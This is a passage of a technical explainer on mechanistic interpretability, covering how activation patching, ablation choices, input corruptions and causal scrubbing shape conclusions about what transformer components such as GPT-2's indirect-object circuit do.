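# What artificial interventions can and cannot show about the causal role of neural network representations

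## How interventions are used to infer what a representation does

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The intermediate results are lists of unlabeled numbers, because training adjusts the network to produce good outputs without specifying what any intermediate number represents. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what these numbers represent and how the network computes with them. Its main experimental tool is the artificial intervention, in which a researcher changes an input or an intermediate result, runs the rest of the computation, and observes the effect on the output.

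Few sciences can intervene on what they study as cleanly as neural network research can, because the experimenter has access to every number in the network and can repeat a run exactly. But a network may respond to an artificial change in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is, and much of the disagreement stems from how networks store information.

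### States, layers and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. In GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model from OpenAI, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. The vector at one layer and one token position for a particular input is called a state, or activation, and each of its entries is called a unit.

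A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions: for each position a head computes a set of weights over the positions up to that point, mixes their states accordingly, and passes on a transformed version of the mixture. MLP layers (short for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time, multiplying the state by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function to the result and multiplying again. Neither kind overwrites the state. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every component adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the state after layer $\ell$ is

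$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector and the other terms are the contributions of each layer's attention heads and MLP. At the end, a last matrix converts the final state into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

Because the state is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one component's term and let the later layers recompute.

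### Information spread over many units

In the residual stream, a concept tends to correspond to a direction, which is a pattern over many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. This is called a distributed representation, and it is harder to interpret than one in which each unit stands for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. There is no particular reason for each unit in the residual stream to stand for one thing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that interacts with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before.

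A case with two units shows what follows. Suppose a network keeps two graded concepts in them, the sentiment of a text and its formality. Sentiment lies along $u = (0.8,\ 0.6)$ and formality along $v = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$, two directions of length one at right angles. A text with sentiment 2 and formality 1 then has the state

$$h = 2u + 1v = (1,\ 2).$$

Neither unit alone represents sentiment or formality. Multiplying the state by $u$ entry by entry and adding the results gives the sentiment, $0.8 \cdot 1 + 0.6 \cdot 2 = 2$. Doing the same with $v$ gives the formality, 1. Suppose an experimenter mistakes the first unit for "the sentiment unit" and sets it to zero. The state becomes $(0,\ 2)$, with sentiment 1.2 and formality 1.6. Because the intervention lowers sentiment and raises formality, either could be the reason for a change in the output.

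The problem is probably worse in real networks, since they seem to represent more concepts than they have units, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. It is less clear that concepts are distributed across units in every part of a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units inside MLP layers are as sparse a basis for describing a computation as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. The rotation argument does not apply to those units, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The case for distributed representation is therefore strongest in the residual stream.

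### Why decoding a concept does not show its use

Fitting a probe takes less work than intervening, so it can be tried first. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers fit to a network's states to predict some concept from them. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it. In the two-unit case, suppose that the next layer multiplies the state only by $u$. A probe would recover formality without error, yet formality would have no influence on the output.

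In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. They could decode the nesting depth from the states, yet removing the directions that carried this information had almost no effect. When they instead blocked the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random link. However, they also intervened on the quantities from which the attention head computes its weights, and the results indicated that the decodable directions did help to set up the link between partners. The lack of an effect from an ablation is therefore weaker evidence that a network does not use the information than it appears to be.

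These models had two layers and one head each. The gap also appears in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 14B, one can often read a thing's category from the model's representations, but the directions involved only weakly control which words the model predicts.

An intervention can also reveal a causal role that a probe misses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, a probe on the states at an object's position recovered the total count poorly, but copying such a state from a two-object image into a one-object image could change the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, the probe was more than 90% accurate but copying the state had no effect, so a researcher relying on the probe alone would have picked the wrong layers.

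### The indirect object task

The most common example in this literature is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", whose natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and worked out how GPT-2 small performs it. They measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

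Wang and colleagues' explanation involves 26 attention heads, most of which carry out a simple procedure. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second group uses this signal to steer attention at the final word, "to", away from "John". The last group, the name mover heads, then attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. Wang and colleagues also found backup name mover heads, which take over only when the regular ones are disabled. The circuit failed the most demanding of their tests, so it is best taken as a good partial account.

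### Four ways of changing a state

Patching needs two runs. The researcher changes the base run, which could process the sentence above, using values from the source run. The source run could process the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, where the right answer is "John". Here $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{src}}$ are the states at the same layer and position in the two runs, and $\tilde h$ is the base run's state after the change.

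**Whole-state patching** replaces everything at the chosen site:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{src}}.$$

Swapping the state at "to" is informative at the intermediate layers where the prediction starts to change from "Mary" to "John". Before the first layer, the state is identical in both runs, so swapping it changes nothing. After the last layer, the state fully determines the prediction, so swapping it always changes "Mary" to "John".

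**Subspace patching** replaces only the part of the state that lies along chosen directions:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{src}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto those directions; for a single direction $u$ of length one, $Px = (u \cdot x)\,u$. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula that reduces to this one when the directions are at right angles. In the two-unit case, take a source text with sentiment −1 and formality 3, whose state is $(-2.6,\ 1.8)$. Patching along $u$ gives $(-1.4,\ 0.2)$, which has the source's sentiment and keeps the base's formality of 1. Swapping the first unit instead gives $(-2.6,\ 2)$, with sentiment −0.88 and formality 3.16, which match neither text. The result therefore depends on using the right direction, and some methods,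 notably distributed alignment search (DAS), find it by training.

**Ablation** removes what a component contributes. If $c$ is the component's output and $r$ its replacement, then

$$\tilde h = h - c + r,$$

where $r$ may be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its output on another input. In the last case ablation is itself a kind of patching.

**Steering** adds a vector $v$ to the state with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher sets:

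$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average state on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that do not. The method does not restrict $\alpha$ to values that the network would reach by itself.

These techniques have overlapping names because of their history. Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable by setting that variable to the value it would have had under a different cause and leaving the rest alone. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, identify the resulting quantity, the natural indirect effect, as what patching estimates. Jesse Vig and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2020. At about the same time, Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions, which swap states between runs to test whether they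 behave like the variables of a hypothesised causal model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls facts. They added random noise to the input vectors, then restored single states until the right answer came back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat all three as variants of one technique.

### From a changed output to a claim about the model

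Researchers usually infer that a model uses a part in a particular way if intervening on that part changes the output as predicted. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that if the prediction shifts, the patched activation "is deemed causally responsible for that behavior". In their example, they ran a sound classifier on the sound of a vacuum cleaner and patched the output of its first MLP layer into a run on rain. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification switched. The same happened when they patched only the second MLP layer, or only the third. Since any one of the three patches was enough, the experiment does not show whether the network depends on any particular one of these layers.

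Such overstatement is common, at least in wording. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported, for example when a paper describes a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. They classified claims largely by their verbs, so the figure measures loose wording and gives little indication of how many findings are wrong.

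An intervention may support three different claims. The first is that a part **suffices** to control the output, and the second is that the model **needs** the part. Heimersheim and Nanda use two hypothetical circuits to show that neither claim implies the other. In one, the answer requires both A and B, so restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not recover the answer, but corrupting A alone in a clean run ruins it. In the other, either A or B is enough, so restoring A recovers the answer and corrupting A has no effect.

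Even sufficiency has more than one meaning, and Barez and colleagues give two tests for it. In one, the researcher patches the part into a run that lacks the relevant information and lets everything downstream respond. In the other, the researcher holds everything outside the part at reference values. An attention head that detects the repeated "John" could pass the first test and fail the second, because its signal reaches the output only through later heads, which the second test freezes.

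Heimersheim and Nanda accept a patch that breaks a behaviour as evidence that the patched part is necessary for it. Joshi and colleagues also require a claim that the network's output on the same sentence would have been different without that part, and a statement of what else is held fixed. The first requirement is easy to meet because a researcher can rerun the network on the same sentence. The second matters because the choice of what to hold fixed can change the result. If a researcher ablates the name mover heads and lets the backup heads respond, the name movers look less important than they do when the backups are held fixed.

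The third claim is that the part belongs to the model's **natural mechanism**, meaning that the model produces its answer through this part when nobody intervenes. This is usually the claim people are interested in, and it does not follow from the other two. For example, the backup heads copy "Mary" to the output once the name movers are removed, and an experiment on the damaged network would show this, but they do not normally play that role without the intervention.

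## How constructed inputs decide what an experiment can find

A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" has to choose two sentences before touching any state, and the choice already rules out much of what the experiment could find. Let $c(x)$ be a component's output on input $x$. Patching that component changes the base state by

$$\tilde h - h_{\text{base}} = c(x_{\text{src}}) - c(x_{\text{base}}).$$

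If a component gives the same output on both inputs, patching it has no effect, even if the model could not do the task without it. To finish "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model relies on the text being English, on a name coming next, and on that name probably being one that has already appeared. When the source sentence differs only in who gave the drink, the model processes these facts almost identically in both runs, so patching cannot detect that processing.

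Any sentence sets off many computations at once. Comparing two sentences that differ by one word cancels most of them, which is usually what the researcher wants. Measuring the logit difference between two candidate answers cancels more. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) imagine an attention head that raises the logits of all names. It would make "Mary" more probable, but if it raised "John" by the same amount, the logit difference would not change. Researchers can ignore such a head when studying how the model chooses between two names, but they have to account for it, and use a different pair of sentences, when studying why the model produces a name at all.

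### Three ways to corrupt one sentence

On the indirect object task, researchers often run the model on a corrupted version of the sentence and restore one component at a time to the value it had on the original. Three ways of corrupting the sentence are common.

| Corruption | What the model processes | What still matches the original |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the names | "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | The first clause, and the fact that one name occurs twice |
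| Three unrelated names | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to" | The wording apart from the names, and the need for a name |
| Noise | The original sentence, with random numbers added to the vector of the second "John" | Every other word |

The same score means different things under different corruptions. Zhang and Nanda normalize the logit difference (LD) so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery:

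$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

The difference averages 3.56 on the original sentences, so after a swap it should be about −3.56. A patch that only destroyed the model's preference between the two names would bring the difference to 0 and score 0.5, even though it restored nothing. If the corrupted sentence instead uses three unrelated names, it contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the difference starts near 0 on average and the same patch scores about 0.

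The corruption also affects which measure of the output is usable. Two heads in GPT-2 small push the model's output away from the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, too low for these heads to lower it further. They missed both heads when they measured probability, but could still find them with the logit difference.

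The results also depend on which names are corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that corrupting the second "John" lets researchers trace which name or position the model should pick, while corrupting the other two shows where the model processes the names themselves.

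Meng and colleagues used noise as the corruption in causal tracing and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", once with noise and once by replacing one landmark with the other. They restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16, but with replacement the peak was hardly visible. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

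Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in the indirect object task. On ordinary sentences the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". After a swap they correctly attended to "John" in the same way. Under noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John", so the noise had disrupted how they choose a name as well as removing the information about who gave the drink. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalized scale) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. They also found that swaps gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic tasks, so noise does not always exaggerate how localized a computation is.

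Someone who uses noise must also decide how much to add. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) varied the noise amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small and obtained different circuits, with the most variable results around 0.2. Corruptions that move the input further also strengthen the interactions between components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching from original into corrupted and patching in the reverse direction ranked the heads of GPT-2 small similarly when the corruption was a swap (a correlation of 0.919), but much less so when it introduced three new names (0.509).

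### When the score depends on the prompts

Researchers often judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness. On this task, faithfulness is the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit with other reasonable procedures and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Much of this spread came from how they ablated, but some came from which sentences they used as inputs.

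The task's 15 templates allow two orders of names. The answer is the first name in ABBA sentences ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to [Mary]") and the second in BABA sentences ("John and Mary … John gave a drink to [Mary]"). The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA, but its scores varied far more between individual sentences than between the two orders. Under a fixed procedure, the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences.

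*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) makes the outliers look less alarming. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some sentences. If the full model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the circuit is off by only 0.2 but scores 2,100%. If the full model's effect were 0.8, the same error would change the score by 25 percentage points. Wu and colleagues checked this on three tasks in two small models. The worst scores came from sentences where the full model's effect was tiny, and the absolute error on those sentences tended to be smaller than elsewhere.

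But Miller and colleagues also found the gap between ABBA and BABA when they averaged the logit differences before dividing, so small denominators cannot account for it. A likelier reason is that the model handles the two orders differently. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence from a single ordinary run, without a corrupted partner. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into one cluster for ABBA and one for BABA. One of the name movers, head 9 in layer 9, received markedly different signals in the two cases. In BABA, several earlier heads marked the answer as the second item of a pair. In ABBA, the answer is the first item, so that signal cannot work, and the head relied instead on broader cues about parallel structure. These descriptions of the signals are only suggestive because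 a language model wrote them, but the clusters do not depend on them.

In Pythia-160M, an openly released model of similar size, the circuits clustered by the wording of the template instead. So a set of sentences that covers the relevant variation for one model may miss it for another.

### Rephrasing, resampling and other templates

Most recent studies find circuits automatically. They estimate the effect of patching each edge (a connection between two components), average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the edges with the largest effects. They commonly compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of 80/120, or 0.67.

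Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits repeatedly in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. The average index between the resulting circuits was 0.561 when they resampled the prompts with replacement, 0.790 with new prompts from the same generator, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing changed the circuits less than resampling did, but the averages are not strictly comparable, because drawing with replacement leaves out more than a third of the prompts each time and they paraphrased only two of their three tasks. The patching effects of individual edges also varied from prompt to prompt. When calculated exactly, an edge's effect typically varied by about half its average size, and the usual fast approximations made the relative variation larger. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its index is at least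 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, suggests the same conclusion about rephrasing. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the circuits found before and after rewording one task's instruction had an edge overlap of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%, and random circuits by less than 5%.

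Wu and colleagues got a far less reassuring result by finding a circuit for each sentence separately. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. One circuit should have promoted plural verbs, but when they patched it into a different sentence, the model favored singular verbs. They also tried models trained to have mostly zero weights, hoping that these would use one circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose, but on one of the two tasks the overlap between unrelated tasks rose about as much.

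These findings are compatible if averaging conceals differences between prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao tested this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) by deliberately mixing addition with a task that asked which object was in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task (where 1 would match the full model), and the circuit for the box task had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit can thus score well on a whole dataset without the score revealing that it combines two mechanisms.

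Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, complexity or subject matter within single tasks and tested each circuit on the other variants. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. The score of a circuit for finding the object in the first box dropped from 0.93 to 0.27 when the question was about the eighth box. One-way transfer may mean that one mechanism contains the other, so the 86 one-way pairs can't all be counted as evidence of separate mechanisms. Edge overlap was a poor guide to transfer, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

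What an experiment finds also depends on how finely the researcher divides the network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits across examples of the same task, for six tasks and five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. For single neurons, the figure was 3.9%. The coarse circuits were consistent partly because they were hardly specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy by almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Finer-grained circuits may still have a stable core. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes circuits of about 500 edges for different phrasings of one indirect object question, and all of them shared 66 edges.

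### Natural text and the BERT neuron

Natural text can be just as narrow as constructed inputs, as an early case shows. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that produced the highest values in single neurons of the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples were historical events that began with a date. In a collection of novels, its top examples were about people taking documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

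Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the 25 neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four datasets. Random directions in the state looked as meaningful as neurons. Both showed a clear pattern in about 80% of cases, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences. Their explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's state space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are then likely to resemble each other, whether or not the direction represents anything. Some directions tracked a concept across datasets, and others only within one. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons, but anyone who patched neuron 221 using only Quora questions could easily mistake it for a song neuron.

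In natural text, sentences with singular and plural subjects also differ in length, topic and vocabulary, and a patch between two of them transfers all these differences at once. In a constructed minimal pair such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", only the number of the subject changes, so it must be the source of any difference in the verb.

An experiment can have the advantages of both. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used minimal pairs like this one to find a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B. Setting these parts to their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping their values between the two sentences had 83% of the effect of changing the subject. They then took 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia and wrote a partner for each by hand,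 and the same two tests gave 73% and 82%. The circuit also still worked when a relative clause separated subject and verb, although it failed on templates with an added adverb.

This is better evidence of a general mechanism than a high edge overlap, because Yao and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and measured its effect on new sentences. It is also some evidence against the view of Wu and colleagues, who suspect that no circuit can cover a whole task, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also studied subject–verb agreement, but they used smaller models and compared lists of edges. Two searches can return different edges even when either circuit would work on both sets of sentences.

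A narrow set of inputs can still support useful conclusions. If patching a head between ABBA sentences reliably changes the answer, the head can influence which name the model picks in such sentences, which refutes the claim that it has no influence. Finding no effect is much weaker evidence, since the head may have given the same output on both prompts. The main risk is giving the result too broad a name. "The circuit for indirect object identification" suggests that the result covers any sentence with an indirect object, in any wording, while the evidence may only concern how one model chooses between two names in 15 templates.

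## How the replacement value shapes the result of an ablation

Much of the variation in Miller and colleagues' faithfulness scores came from how they ablated the rest of the model. The method matters because later layers compute with whatever values they receive, so ablating a component means replacing its output with a chosen vector, even if that vector is all zeros.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

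Suppose that a component outputs 12 along some direction when the right answer is the first name in the sentence, and 10 when it is the second. The later layers subtract 11 and double the result, which gives the logit of the first name minus that of the second. In the intact model, the right name's logit is always 2 higher than the other name's. If these two names are the only candidates, the model's average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer) is 0.13.

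Mean ablation inserts 11. The model then gives each name a probability of one half, and the loss rises by 0.57. Resample ablation inserts the component's output on a random input from the same dataset, which is the right value half the time. A wrong value puts the wrong name's logit 2 above the right name's, and the average loss rises by 1.00. Zero ablation inserts 0, which gives a logit difference of −22 on every input. The loss rises by almost 11, even though zero ablation removes no more information about the input than mean ablation does.

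*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information in the replacement value. The replacement may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other components' outputs and lead to states that never occurred in training. In the example, mean ablation causes only deletion. Spoofing accounts for the additional 0.43 under resampling and the additional 10 or so under zero ablation.

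To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $M(x; a)$ its prediction when the component's output is $a$. They call this optimal ablation. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement, as in resampling, causes the average of the damage that its possible values would cause as constants, and none of those can be below the minimum. In the example, the best constant is the mean. In real networks the two usually differ, because the later layers are nonlinear and the mean may be a value that the component never produces.

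Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by these older methods could therefore have been avoided with a different replacement value. Replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names came much closer to optimal ablation, which did 88.9% as much damage. However, this method requires someone to construct a suitable partner for every sentence, and the partner's output can still contain information about the original.

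Li and Janson attribute all the avoidable damage to spoofing, which is right if importance means carrying information that differs between inputs. But Zhang and Nanda's hypothetical head, which raises the logits of all names, does the same thing on every sentence of this task. The task mean or a constant fitted to the task can reproduce that contribution, so both methods will make the head look unimportant. Zero ablation would reveal the contribution, but the measured effect would also include any harm caused by zero being an unusual value.

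The result also depends on what the constant is fitted to do. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the task mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 steps to reduce the language-modeling loss on the task. Li and Janson instead try to match the intact model's predictions. Fitting the constant to improve the answers could make the ablated model better than the original, for instance when the component is a head that normally makes the right name less likely.

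### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, uses resampling even though a resampled value can give later layers false information about the input. When researchers say that a component does not matter, they usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the task. Later layers may still depend on the output's typical size or spread. Resampling preserves these and breaks only the link to the current input, whereas zero and mean ablation also remove the variation. If the component is irrelevant, a value from another input should do no harm. Resampling is therefore a strict test of irrelevance, but a poor measure of how important a relevant component is.

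Causal scrubbing extends this test to a whole explanation. The researcher states a hypothesis about which components compute which quantities, and from which inputs. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, D combines the two checks with "or", and C is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), A may take its output from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 also exceeds 3, but B may not, because 0 does not. C may take its output from any run. The algorithm works back from the model's output to its inputs, making every kind of replacement the hypothesis allows, at random and all in the same run. If performance drops, the hypothesis is missing something that matters.

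Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether brackets are balanced. Their most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, and two less detailed versions recovered 84% and 88%, where 100% is the intact model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. They also studied induction, in which a model that has seen "Harry Potter" earlier in a text predicts "Potter" after the next "Harry". The standard account of induction in a two-layer model recovered only 35%, but a revised version that allowed information to flow along several more paths recovered 86%. One of the researchers later wrote that the group gave up interpretability work because of such negative results.

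A hypothesis can score well under causal scrubbing and still be wrong. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. It can also give a hypothesis a higher score for ignoring a correlation. If two terms with variance 1 are perfectly correlated, their sum has variance 4, but drawing them from separate inputs reduces this to 2. If that variance was harmful noise, reducing it improves the scrubbed model's performance and inflates the hypothesis's score.

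### When other components make up for the damage

An ablation can understate a component's importance, even with a well-chosen replacement value, if the rest of the network compensates for the loss, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required for it, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In several cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some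 late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

To measure this, one has to compare two quantities. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the answer's logit when everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the later layers can respond to the ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

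$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Someone who ranked heads by ablation would credit this one with less than half of what it contributes. If the repair were complete, the head would appear to contribute nothing.

Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text from the models' training data. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that a single simple mechanism probably doesn't explain self-repair, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

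One needs no response from any other component. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final state by a factor $S$ proportional to the state's length, a step called LayerNorm in these models. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the state, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything left in the state counts for more:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

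Suppose the right answer's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.02 \cdot 15 - 1.02 \cdot 0.5 = -0.21$. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale produces a self-repair of 0.29 even if no later head or MLP changes its output. On average this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication because the fractions vary so much. The replacement value also affects how often the state becomes shorter. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, this happened in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero.

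McGrath and colleagues saw the other mechanism in the late MLP layers. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, their net effect is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ and the self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this self-repair. Different neurons were involved on different prompts, however, and in the case they examined, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

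They also found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been ablated. These heads may respond to a signal that a name still needs to be copied, and the regular name movers normally remove that signal.

Incomplete repair may be tolerable if the goal is only to find which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest, so they may still rank at the top even if repair greatly reduces their measured effects. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified, particularly if repair reduces some components' measured effects more than others'.

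### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has one main explanation, and that researchers missed it because each ablation tests only one replacement value. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping the core's values between partners removed 53–57% of the models' margin for the right answer.

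Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m$, and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then amounts to the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

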